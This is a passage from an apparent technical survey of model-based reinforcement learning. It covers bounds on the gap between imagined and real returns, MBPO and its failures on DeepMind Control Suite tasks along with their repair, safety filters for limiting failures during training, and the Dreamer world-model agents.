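Theorem 4.1 leads to an algorithm with *monotonic improvement*, meaning that no update lowers the policy's real return. The agent collects data, fits a model, and chooses the policy with the highest imagined return minus C. Suppose the old policy really earns 60, a new one earns 75 in the model, and C is 10. The new policy is then guaranteed to earn at least 65 in reality. If no new policy's imagined return minus C is above 60, the agent has to keep the old one.

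The guarantee depends on several assumptions that practical agents do not meet:

- The agent knows an upper limit on the model's error. In practice, it estimates the error from held-out data, which may not include the rare states where the model is worst.
- The agent knows the largest policy change over all states, including those it has never visited.
- The agent finds the exact best policy for the penalised objective. Neural-network agents make a limited number of gradient steps instead, and MBPO does not subtract C at all.

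*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that when agents search with a world model before each action, their value function evaluates a learned policy that does not search, while the search chooses the actions. The values therefore describe a different policy from the one that acts, and improving one policy need not improve the other.

The bounds are useful for finding out what makes the gap grow. They give reasons to shorten rollouts, limit each policy change and collect new data before the policy has moved far. They are much less useful for calculating how large the gap is for a particular agent.

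### Tighter bounds under narrower conditions

A learned model may be accurate in some regions and inaccurate in others. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) proved a bound for rollouts that end before the real or imagined trajectory leaves a region where the model is accurate. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and a one-step error of at most 0.01, their formula subtracts about 0.29 from the return of a five-reward rollout, which can be at most 4.9. The bound is informative, but it covers only the return within the rollout.

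The agent also cannot tell when the real trajectory would have left the region where the model is accurate. The resulting algorithm, MACURA, therefore checks only the imagined trajectory, and uses disagreement within an ensemble to estimate where that region is.

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, bounded the gap using the model's average errors on the current policy's data. For tasks that end and restart, the gap is at most

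N(L_R/γ + K·L_P) / (1/D − γ)

where N is the average episode length, and L_R and L_P are the average errors in the predicted reward and next state. K limits how sharply values can change between nearby states in the model. D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action.

The bound holds only if D is below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, an action that the old policy takes 50% of the time can rise only to just under 50.5%. Even increasing an action's probability by a factor of 1.005 doubles the bound compared with no policy change.

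The strict limit guards against model errors in places the old policy rarely visits. In one of the paper's examples, the old policy almost never enters a region where every action is penalised. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, but this hardly affects its average error because the data contains so few visits. The best policy in the model goes straight to that region. Under the limit, an action that the old policy takes once in a thousand tries stays almost as rare after the update.

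On 57 Atari games, the DeepSPI agent improved on PPO, a widely used method that discourages large policy changes. DeepSPI trains its policy on real data and uses the model only to learn better internal features. A variant that trained its policy on imagined trajectories had a lower median score than the baselines. Delgrange and colleagues attribute this partly to training the model only on fresh data.

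### Ranking policies with an inaccurate model

A model that underestimates every policy's return by the same amount still ranks the policies correctly. A bound on absolute error does not distinguish this case from one in which the model underestimates one policy's return and overestimates another's, which can change their ranking.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derived a bound in which errors shared by two policies cancel. They also trained 45 policies on each of two simulated robots and compared the real returns with predictions from 500-step rollouts. The model ordered about 98% of policy pairs correctly for a running robot and 90% for a walking one. The simulation lemma usually gives no guarantee for rollouts this long.

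The rankings were less useful for further training. After 500 more gradient steps against the fixed model, the real returns of ten policies per task fell by an average of 22 on the running task and 29 on the walking task. Their predicted returns did not rise on average, so this was not the usual form of model exploitation. It was also hard to prove a ranking correct. A procedure that checked it with up to eight real tests certified only 13% of its choices on the running task and none on the walking task.

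### How much data tabular planning needs

When the states fit in a table, planning in an estimated model uses data almost as efficiently as possible. The standard theorems assume a *generative model*, which here means a simulator that the learner can query about any state and action. The learner samples every state-action pair N times, estimates the probabilities by counting, and finds the best policy for the resulting model.

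*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a lower limit that Azar and colleagues established in 2013. With S states and A actions, no algorithm can reliably find a policy within ε of the best in every environment unless it has on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved that simple planning in the estimated model can reach this limit when ε is small enough. *Minimax optimal* means that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

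An analysis based directly on the simulation lemma would require about S/(1 − γ) times as many samples, or 10,000 times as many with 100 states and γ = 0.99. The lemma requires an accurate estimate of the whole next-state distribution and assumes that all the errors push the value in the same direction, but planning requires only the average value of the next state, and random sampling errors partly cancel.

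Earlier proofs also applied only when the learner had at least SA/(1 − γ)² samples. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lowered this minimum to about SA/(1 − γ) for two modified planning algorithms. At γ = 0.99, the minimum falls from roughly 10,000 samples per state-action pair to 100. To get within 1 of the best return when the maximum is 100, the formula still gives about a million samples per pair.

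These results specify how much data is enough, whereas the convergence theorems for tabular planning guarantee only that the values eventually become correct. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar optimality result for fixed datasets, provided that planning penalises poorly estimated transitions.

A robot cannot query any state it likes, so it has to reach states by exploring. In *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that keeps every model consistent with its data and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable one. If that model is wrong, following the policy produces data that rules the model out. The agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows at most logarithmically with episode length, and is smaller when returns vary little between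 episodes.

The proof assumes that the total reward in an episode is at most 1 and that one of the candidate models is exactly right. A designer can rescale the rewards to meet the first assumption, but cannot easily check whether a neural network can represent the true dynamics.

### Harm while the agent collects data

All these results concern average return, so none of them limits the harm an agent does while it learns. Suppose one policy always gets a return of 95, while another gets 100 on 99 trips out of 100 and 0 on the remaining trip, when it destroys the robot. The second policy has the higher average, 99, so an update from the first policy to the second counts as an improvement, even though the second would destroy about ten robots over 1,000 training trips.

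Designers can set a separate limit on failures, but many methods enforce it only on average. A limit of 0.01 failures per trip still allows about ten failures in 1,000 trips. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) argue that enforcing the limit on average is not enough for tasks such as collision avoidance, where a single failure can be catastrophic.

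Their method, Dyna-SAuR, uses imagined failures to prevent real ones. The designer specifies which states count as failures and supplies some initial data. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of models on the real data, and use their disagreement to identify where predictions are reliable.
2. Train a *safety filter* entirely in imagination. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that stays in safe states with reliable predictions, and a large penalty for leaving them.
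3. Train the control policy on real and imagined data with the filter switched on. If the policy proposes an action that the filter rejects, the filter substitutes the closest action it allows.
4. Add the new real transitions to the data and start again. As the reliable region grows, the filter can allow more actions.

The filter has to look ahead, because a state can be safe now and still make failure unavoidable. For example, a cart moving too fast to stop before a barrier has not failed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter also receives a small penalty for being restrictive, since otherwise it could avoid failure by blocking almost every action.

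Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal and on a simulated two-legged walker. It had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than the other methods, with at most one per run on the cart task. Among the methods designed for safety, it had the highest return on the cart task and about the same return as the best on the walker. A related Dyna-style agent with no safety mechanism had a higher return on both tasks, so the filter reduced return.

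The failure counts exclude failures during initial data collection, which on a real robot would need some other safe controller. The filter protects the agent only if the model is accurate wherever the ensemble's predictions agree. Eisele and colleagues checked this condition by experiment but did not prove it. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, returns stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the reliable region was growing too slowly.

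## Short imagined rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues presented a practical algorithm, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), alongside their bounds in 2019. MBPO adds imagined transitions to soft actor-critic (SAC) and is otherwise the same, so comparing the two shows directly whether imagination helps. For about five years it appeared to help a great deal, and many later methods copied MBPO's design, until researchers tested it on a different set of simulated robots.

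### How MBPO works

MBPO repeats the following steps. The numbers are typical settings from the original work and a later reimplementation.

1. Take one action in the real environment with the current policy, and store the transition in a real buffer.
2. Every 250 real steps, retrain an ensemble of seven networks on the real buffer. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward and for every variable that describes the state.
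3. Draw 400 states from the real buffer. From each one, run the current policy in the model for k steps, picking one of the networks at random for each step. Store the results in a second buffer, which holds only imagined transitions.
4. Make 20 to 40 SAC updates. In a minibatch of 256 transitions, about 243 (95%) come from the imagined buffer and 13 from the real one.

Each network trains on a different random sample of the real data. Switching networks during a rollout makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any one network.

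Several earlier methods started their imagined rollouts at the start of the task. To practise the last part of a 1,000-step task, an agent needed a model that stayed accurate for nearly 1,000 steps, and some researchers shortened the test tasks to avoid this problem. MBPO starts its rollouts from states in the real buffer, which come from every stage of the task, so the rollouts can be short however long the task is. Janner and colleagues describe the original Dyna as the special case in which k is 1.

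Frauenknecht and colleagues give two reasons why these rollouts reduce the need for real data. First, the rollouts follow the current policy, so they show the results of actions the agent would take now, whereas the real buffer records what older policies did. Second, they let the agent make more updates before it overuses its real data. At 20 updates per step, MBPO draws each real transition about 256 times, compared with 5,120 for SAC alone. If k is 1, it draws each imagined transition about 12 times.

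The designer can lengthen the rollouts as the model improves. On Hopper, a simulated leg that has to hop forwards, the rollout length k stayed at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps and then rose steadily to 15 by step 100,000. It rose to 25 on some tasks and stayed at 1 on others.

### The 2019 results

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments, with five runs per task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after three million. MBPO learned Hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, in 40 minutes. Its final performance was similar to that of the best model-free methods.

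The large number of updates did not explain the gain. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC a similar number of updates on Hopper without any imagined data, it learned only slightly faster than usual. Keeping the rollout length k at 1 throughout, instead of following the rollout schedule, retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

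The experiments also tested for model exploitation. On Hopper, a policy's return in the model closely matched its real return, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. If a policy had been exploiting the model, the model would have overestimated its return.

### One robot in two simulators

The DeepMind Control Suite and Gym each have a version of Hopper, and both run on the MuJoCo physics engine. The Control Suite version has an extra joint and keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Its episodes run for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls, while the Gym version ends the episode at a fall.

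In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained several algorithms on both versions, with 30 runs for each. One was Aligned Latent Models (ALM), which Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Simplifying Model-based RL* to address objective mismatch. ALM compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, predicts how those numbers will change, and trains its policy on the predictions. It trains the compression, the model and the policy with a single objective, so that all three help increase the return.

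In Gym, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. In the Control Suite, neither earned any reward, while SAC struggled but learned something. When Voelcker and colleagues removed early termination from the Gym version, MBPO had trouble, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before. Early termination therefore cannot explain why ALM failed in the Control Suite.

### The audit on 21 tasks

In a 2025 ICML paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil extended the comparison to six Gym tasks and 15 Control Suite tasks. They ran MBPO and SAC six times on each task, with the same settings in both suites. They kept k at 1 so that compounding error could not cause any failure.

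In Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC on every task. In the Control Suite, it never improved on a random policy in six of the 15 tasks, although SAC started improving almost at once. In the remaining tasks, MBPO's results ranged from matching SAC to learning more slowly. (A later paper by the same researchers counts seven complete failures among the 15.)

ALM also failed to improve on a random policy in six tasks, but it performed well when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained its policy on real transitions instead of imagined ones. A quirk of SAC is unlikely to explain these failures, because ALM builds on a different method, DDPG, which explores by adding random noise to the actions of a deterministic policy.

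About 1,000 papers had cited MBPO by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two that had tested it in the Control Suite. Computing time may be one reason. They estimate that the original code would have needed 104 days on a graphics processor to run MBPO on six tasks, while their faster version took about four days.

### Searching for the cause

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first measured how accurate the models were on their own training data, the transitions in the replay buffer. They divided the size of the error by the size of the true answer, so a model that always output zeros would score 100%. In Gym, the errors settled well below 25%. In the failed Control Suite tasks, they settled above 25%, and on the Hopper tasks above 100%.

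They then varied the share of imagined data from 0%, which amounts to SAC, to 95% on two failed tasks, in which Hopper and a humanoid robot have to stand up. Returns fell as the share rose, and for the humanoid even a small share reduced them severely. This suggested that the imagined data caused the failures, since SAC learned both tasks without it.

Poor tuning was another possible explanation, so Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 combinations of settings on the same two tasks, in 441 runs. They varied the model's size and learning rate, how often it was retrained and how many rollouts it generated. Some combinations reduced the model's error, but none produced a policy that kept improving. One run on Hopper briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same number of steps.

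Next they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every imagined transition was correct. MBPO now improved on tasks where it had failed completely, so model error had caused at least part of the problem. But on four of the six tasks tested, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, whereas in Gym it had matched or beaten SAC even with a learned model.

One possible reason is the instability that van Hasselt and colleagues identified in agents that use a model to continue from stored states. This instability can occur even with a perfect model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not test whether it was the cause.

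MBPO's Q-values were clearly wrong. Control Suite rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 every correct value lies between 0 and 100. In some failed tasks the estimates fell to around −100 million, while in others they stayed near zero. In the tasks with a four-legged robot, they were too high. The extreme underestimates were much milder with the perfect model, which suggests that model errors caused most of them. Layer normalisation also reduced the problem, but MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC.

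Finally, they tested for loss of plasticity by resetting networks every 20,000 steps. Resetting the model made no difference. Resetting the policy and critic helped MBPO beat ordinary SAC by a large margin on both four-legged tasks and make some progress on humanoid walking. But SAC also benefits from resets, and with them it did much better than MBPO on most tasks, so loss of plasticity was only part of the explanation.

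Barkley and Fridovich-Keil closed most of the gap between the two suites less than a year after concluding that it was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it.

### Two faults in the model

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (October 2025, revised 2026), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced most of the failures to the way MBPO trains its model.

A failing agent collects poor data, so it is hard to tell whether a bad model caused the failure or resulted from it. To separate the two, researchers recorded everything a successful SAC agent experienced while learning to make the humanoid stand. They then fed these transitions to MBPO's model gradually, as if MBPO were collecting them itself. Even with this data, the model predicted rewards near zero when the real rewards were well above zero.

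They attribute this to scale. Each network predicts the reward and all the state variables together, and MBPO does not put these targets on a common scale. With a squared-error loss, for example, a 10% error in a velocity of 20 adds 4 to the loss, while predicting 0 for a reward of 1 adds only 1. Training therefore concentrates on the velocities. The earlier measure of model error would hardly have revealed the problem. If the state variables have a combined size of 50, a model that gets only that reward wrong has an error of about 2%.

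The critic then learns mostly from these false rewards. Suppose the robot really earns 1 on every step, so the correct value with a discount factor of 0.99 is 100. If the model generates 95% of each minibatch and gives those steps a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.05 and the critic settles at 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. The critic therefore assigns a very low value to a nearly perfect policy, so training only weakly favors it.

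The remedy is to rescale each target using its average and spread in the real buffer, then convert the model's predictions back to the original scale. On the humanoid standing task, this made the predicted rewards accurate and let the critic's values rise. The policy did better than random behaviour for the first time, but still did worse than SAC.

The other fault was in how the model represents the next state. Like many model-based methods, MBPO predicts the change in the state, s′ − s, and adds it to the current state. This usually makes learning easier because most variables change little in one step. On the humanoid task, however, the networks output a much higher variance than on Walker2d in Gym, even though the Control Suite is deterministic. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had the model predict s′ directly, the variance fell sharply. The published variance curves show only one run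 each, and changes in state have a different natural scale from states, so the effect on returns is better evidence.

They measured that effect by trying every combination of the two changes on the seven failed tasks.

| Model predicts | Original targets | Rescaled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | close to random | modest improvement, returns still low |
| Next state | close to random | better than SAC on five of seven tasks |

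The five successes were the three humanoid tasks and the two four-legged ones. The repaired version still matched MBPO's original performance on all six Gym tasks.

### Why filtering the imagined data did not help

Several successors to MBPO try to discard bad imagined transitions. M2AC, which Pan, He and colleagues introduced in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020), compares the chosen network's prediction with those of the other networks. It keeps a fixed fraction of the transitions, those on which the networks agree most, even if every prediction is poor. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to the remaining disagreement from the rewards of those transitions.

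MACURA, by Frauenknecht and colleagues, uses a threshold instead. It ends a rollout as soon as the networks disagree by more than

κ = ξ × û

where û is the 95th percentile of the disagreement after one imagined step, averaged over all the rounds of rollouts so far. The designer chooses ξ. As the model improves, the threshold usually falls, so the agent accepts rough predictions early on and demands better ones later. MACURA also makes fewer updates when it has kept less imagined data.

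On the Gym robots, MACURA learned much faster than MBPO and M2AC, and its final performance was often better than SAC's. Some of this advantage came from better exploration, because MACURA adds noise that changes gradually from one action to the next, while the standard version of MBPO in the comparison adds none. Without this noise, MACURA did substantially worse on the Gym humanoid. A very strict threshold made learning unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the remaining imagined transitions were too similar to one another.

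Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested both methods on the Control Suite task of making the humanoid stand. With the original model, neither did better than a random policy, but both learned with the repaired one. The test was narrow, with a single task, one-step rollouts and little tuning.

This is probably because disagreement between the networks does not reveal an error they all share. All seven learn from the same badly scaled targets, so they can all predict rewards near zero. Abbas and colleagues had found a similar weakness in ensembles of networks that were too small. MACURA's filter is even less likely to detect this error because it compares only the predicted states. M2AC's penalty further lowers rewards that are already too low.

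### The remaining Hopper failures

MBPO still performed worse than SAC after the repair on the two Hopper tasks in the Control Suite, standing and hopping. The predicted rewards were accurate and the variance was lower, but learning still stalled.

One possible cause is the sensor that measures the force on Hopper's foot. Its reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, but the model describes each variable with a bell curve, which has a single peak. Suppose the reading will be 10 if the foot lands on the next step and 0 if it doesn't, and the model cannot predict which will happen. The best-fitting bell curve is centred on 5, so many imagined transitions contain a reading that the real sensor would not produce.

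When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor from the robot's observations, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on standing but not on hopping. The sensor therefore explains at most one of the two failures. A model that can represent several separate outcomes might solve the problem without removing the sensor, but they did not test one.

### Dyna, MBPO and the choice of benchmark

The repair shows that MBPO's worst failures came largely from its implementation. Its model predicted unscaled rewards and changes in state, neither of which Dyna requires. With both choices corrected, MBPO outperformed SAC in five tasks where imagined data had previously prevented any learning.

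But an implementation fault can be surprisingly harmful in a Dyna agent. Unlike SAC, MBPO has a model that could misjudge the rewards, and it takes 95% of its training data from that model, so a badly chosen scale in one component was enough to stop the whole agent from learning. The fault produced no obvious warning and persisted through hundreds of tuning runs. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil argued in their audit that model learning cannot be treated as a separate problem, because a Dyna agent depends on its model to generate useful experience, and their argument still holds after the repair.

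The follow-up does not explain why MBPO failed to beat SAC on some of the audit's tasks even with a perfect model. It also does not fix ALM, which uses a different kind of model, so it is unclear whether scaling causes ALM's failures.

Other Dyna-style agents also do well in the Control Suite. MAD-TD performs well on its hardest tasks with only 5% imagined data. Voelcker and colleagues designed MAD-TD after testing how accurately a critic values actions missing from the replay buffer. They trained a model-free agent to make a simulated dog walk and held out 5% of its transitions. They then returned the simulator to the states in those transitions and took the actions the current policy would choose. The critic had a larger error on these new transitions than on the held-out ones, and it overestimated more as the number of updates per real step increased.

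A model also has errors on untried actions, but Voelcker and colleagues expect them to do less harm than the critic's errors. The policy searches for the actions that the critic rates most highly, so it tends to find ones that the critic overrates, whereas the model's errors do not depend on this search. Voelcker and colleagues also found that adding more generated data was not enough by itself, since MAD-TD outperformed SynthER, which fills the buffer with artificial transitions that resemble the stored ones instead of showing what the current policy would do.

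MAD-TD adapts its model from TD-MPC2, which performs well on the Control Suite's Hopper. DreamerV3 performs well on the suite as a whole, although it trains its policy inside a much more elaborate model. These results show that imagined data can work in the Control Suite. They are weaker evidence about why it works, because TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 differ from MBPO in many ways.

A researcher who tested MBPO only in Gym would have concluded that it was far better than SAC, while one who tested it only on the Control Suite tasks where it failed would have concluded that it was useless. Both suites use similar robots and the same physics engine, but they differ in their rewards, joint stiffness, time steps and rules for ending an episode. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared these differences and found that no single one explains all the results. An average over many tasks can also mislead, because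 it can hide a complete failure on the one task that an engineer cares about.

### A twin-rotor machine and a heat pump

Engineers have applied the same approach to problems with far fewer variables than a humanoid robot, where they can choose a simpler model.

Abdelsalam, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025), in *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics*, controlled a beam with a rotor at each end, which moves somewhat like a helicopter. Their model is an equation instead of a neural network. A method called SINDy starts with a list of candidate terms, such as each variable and its sine and cosine, and finds a combination of a few terms that predicts how fast each variable changes:

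rate of change = Φ(x) Ξ

Φ(x) contains the candidate terms, and Ξ contains their coefficients. The method sets most of these coefficients to zero. For example, it correctly found that the horizontal angle's rate of change equals the horizontal angular velocity. An engineer can read such a model and check it against known physics.

The first version of the model used 1,000 measurements from ten seconds of motion. It predicted the rotor speeds well but not the beam's position. The model improved as the agent collected more data. The agent learned with TD3, an actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. It periodically added imagined rollouts to the buffer that held its real data.

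Abdelsalam and colleagues compared agents that used 400, 800 or no imagined rollouts. All three eventually reached nearly the same average reward, but those with imagined data got there much sooner. To follow a smoothly changing target, the agent with imagined data trained for about 2,500 episodes and the one without for about 4,500. Episodes lasted up to 20 seconds, so that is at most about 14 hours of motion instead of 25. The average reward may not reflect some differences in quality, since the agent without imagined data settled further from a fixed target. The paper does not report how much results varied across repeated runs, and it describes the machine as a laboratory rig but the tracking tests as simulations.

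*Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026) studies heating a building with a heat pump while electricity prices change from hour to hour. Real experience accumulates slowly because a week of data takes a week to collect, and earlier model-based methods needed six to 12 months of data.

Their agent observes 19 numbers, including the time, the indoor temperature, and forecasts of the weather and electricity price. Switching on a heat pump does not change the weather or the price, so the model does not predict them. To imagine heating differently on a past day, the agent replays that day's recorded weather and prices and predicts only the indoor temperature. A second, simpler model estimates the reward. Each imagined transition therefore combines replayed and predicted values, and only one of the 19 state variables is subject to prediction error.

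The agent uses PPO, generates 20 imagined steps for every real one, and runs each rollout for 24 hourly steps. In a standard building simulator, with 30 runs per method, the agent earned more reward after five weeks than PPO alone did after 50. When both trained for ten weeks, the agent with imagined data spent 5.3% less on energy than PPO alone in the coldest fortnight and 17.0% less in a milder one. These figures leave out runs that made the building too uncomfortable.

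Over a day, the model's errors were roughly ten times as large for heating schedules that the building had not experienced as for familiar ones (0.90 °C instead of 0.08 °C by one measure, and 1.66 °C instead of 0.19 °C by another). The agent still learned well from these rollouts. In a smaller test, rollouts of 6 to 96 hours gave similar final results, whereas long rollouts had harmed MBPO on Hopper. This is likely because a building gradually loses extra heat, so an error in the predicted temperature tends to shrink, while a small error in a hopping robot's balance can grow until the robot falls.

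Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues have not yet tested the method in a real building. Their simulated agent received perfect forecasts of weather and prices, and the simulator reset the building at the start of each training week. The simulator also left out the energy and wear of switching a heat pump on and off, an omission that favours the simple on–off control the agent learned.

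## Training policies inside latent world models

MBPO keeps some real transitions in every minibatch. Other agents train their policy on imagined transitions alone, so the policy learns about real rewards only through a model's predictions. The best known of these agents is Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019). Dreamer has since had three more versions.

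Like MBPO, Dreamer uses imagined experience to train on data from the current policy without overusing real transitions. But its policy minibatches contain no real transitions to offset the model's wrong predictions. Dreamer corrects these errors indirectly, by acting in the real environment, storing what happened and retraining the model. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent lacked this correction and exploited its world model, which was trained on a single batch of random play.

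### What the replay buffer still does

Dreamer's replay buffer supplies both the real sequences that train the world model and the states where imagined rollouts begin. Each rollout lasts 15 steps, which is less than a second in a game that runs at 20 steps a second. As in MBPO, starting from these states lets short rollouts cover every stage of a task.

The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in *Nature* as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues' *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). Its minibatches take the newest sequences first and fill the remaining places with uniform draws from the buffer, much as Zhang and Sutton's combined experience replay always includes the newest transition. Prioritised replay also improved DreamerV3, but the published agent omits it for simplicity. An earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues' *Mastering Diverse Domains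 through World Models* (2023), reports a buffer of five million steps and minibatches of 16 sequences, each 64 steps long.

DreamerV3 trains its actor only on imagined sequences. It trains its critic on replayed sequences as well, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones, because replay helps where rewards are hard to predict.

### From images to a latent state

Dreamer's *latent state*, like MuZero's hidden state, summarises what the agent has observed. At each real step t, DreamerV3 computes it as follows:

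1. The *sequence model* updates a recurrent state from the previous state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The *encoder* combines hₜ with the new image and draws a compact description zₜ, which consists of several choices among fixed categories.
3. The *dynamics predictor* guesses zₜ from hₜ alone, without the image.
4. Three further networks read hₜ and zₜ. The reward head predicts the reward, the continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on, and the decoder reconstructs the image.

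No image arrives during imagination, so the agent skips the encoder and uses the dynamics predictor's guess as zₜ.

The recurrent part hₜ can hold information that no single image shows, such as the direction of the moving bullseyes in Talvitie's Shooter game.

Predicting the latent state is also faster than predicting images because the decoder does not have to run during imagination. Hafner and colleagues could generate thousands of trajectories in parallel. Training also pushes the encoder towards descriptions that are easy to predict. But a compact description can leave out a small detail that matters, such as the ball in Pong.

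### Which loss trains which part

| Loss | What it compares | What it mainly trains |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | predicted image, reward and continuation with the real ones | decoder, both heads, and the latent state they read |
| Dynamics | the guess of zₜ with the encoder's zₜ | sequence model and dynamics predictor |
| Representation | the same two | encoder |
| Critic | estimated value with the return from a rollout | critic |
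| Actor | return from a rollout with the critic's estimate | actor |

The dynamics and representation losses measure the same mismatch but change different parts of the model. The dynamics loss makes the guess match the encoder's description, and the representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, makes the description easier to guess. If the representation loss were too strong, the encoder could give every image the same description, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. DreamerV3 therefore disables both losses whenever the mismatch is below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

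In the first Dreamer, the world model stayed fixed while the actor and critic learned. Otherwise, training could have raised the imagined return by making the model predict higher rewards instead of improving the policy.

DreamerV3 also deals with the problem of scale that had crippled MBPO's reward predictions. It passes lists of sensor readings through the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

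which hardly changes small numbers and shrinks large ones. A 10% error in a velocity of 20 then has a squared error of about 0.008 instead of 4. For rewards and values, the network predicts probabilities over a fixed set of bins, so the size of the loss does not depend on the size of the reward.

### Imagined rollouts and lambda-returns

To train its behaviour, DreamerV3 starts from latent states of replayed sequences. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues, and this repeats for 15 steps. The agent then works backwards through the rollout and calculates a *lambda-return* for each state:

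Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

Here cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and vₜ₊₁ is the critic's value for the next state. (The Dreamer papers write this value as vₜ.) At the end of the rollout, the return is the critic's value. With λ = 0, the formula gives the one-step target of ordinary temporal-difference learning. With λ = 1, it adds up every imagined reward and uses the critic only at the end. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95.

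Suppose the corridor robot imagines going from B to C to D, with γ = 0.9. Its critic correctly values D at 1 but values C at 0.4 instead of 0.9. The lambda-return for C is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. For B it is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.79, close to the true value of 0.81. A one-step target for B would be 0.36.

The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor makes an imagined action more likely if its return was higher than the critic's estimate and less likely if it was lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. DreamerV3 divides large returns by their typical range, so the same bonus works for tasks with very different rewards.

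DreamerV3 relies heavily on its critic, even with λ = 0.95. Its discount factor is 0.997, so if the reward were the same at every step, only about 4% of the return would fall within a 15-step rollout, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. Hafner and colleagues found that the first Dreamer was much more sensitive to rollout length without a value function.

The first Dreamer instead adjusted its actor by calculating how a slight change in each action would change the later values, which is possible because the whole rollout passes through neural networks. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, it averaged a score of 823 after five million steps. PlaNet, which searched with a similar model before every action, averaged 332, and the best model-free agent needed 100 million steps to reach 786. DreamerV2 surpassed human performance on Atari games. DreamerV3 dropped the calculation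 through the model and used the simpler rule described above for all tasks.

### DreamerV3 on 150 tasks and in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same learning settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. It matched or beat specialised methods in most of these task groups and beat PPO in all of them. On 57 Atari games, it outperformed MuZero with a fraction of the computation. When training was limited to two hours of play per game, EfficientZero scored highest, but it reset levels early, which makes the comparison difficult. PPO ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 on the same hardware because it reuses each step less.

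Hafner and colleagues varied the number of updates per real step on two tasks. DreamerV3 consistently improved with more updates, whereas model-free agents often get worse. One likely reason for the difference is that every DreamerV3 update uses newly imagined transitions. Larger DreamerV3 models also scored higher and needed less real data.

Another experiment removed either the image signal or the reward and value signals from the training of DreamerV3's latent state. Its performance depended mostly on the image signal. This is evidence against modelling only what helps predict values, at least when rewards are rare, because an agent that has not yet found a reward can still learn from every image.

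DreamerV3's hardest test was the video game Minecraft, where a player must collect 12 items in sequence, from a log to a diamond, in a randomly generated world. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 learned without human examples and received a reward of 1 for each new item. In all ten training runs, it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the other algorithms tested found any. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor.

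By the end of training, DreamerV3 collected a diamond in only 0.4% of Minecraft episodes. The task was also simpler than the normal game, because blocks broke faster and the agent could craft an item with a single command.

### Predicting tokens and predicting pixels

DreamerV3 predicts all the parts of zₜ in one step and treats them as independent once hₜ is known. This is fast, but the predicted parts may be inconsistent with each other. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) presented IRIS, which converts each image into a short series of *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary. A Transformer, the type of network used in language models, predicts the tokens one at a time, so each prediction can depend on the previous tokens. This requires one prediction per token instead of one per image. The actor receives images decoded from the tokens.

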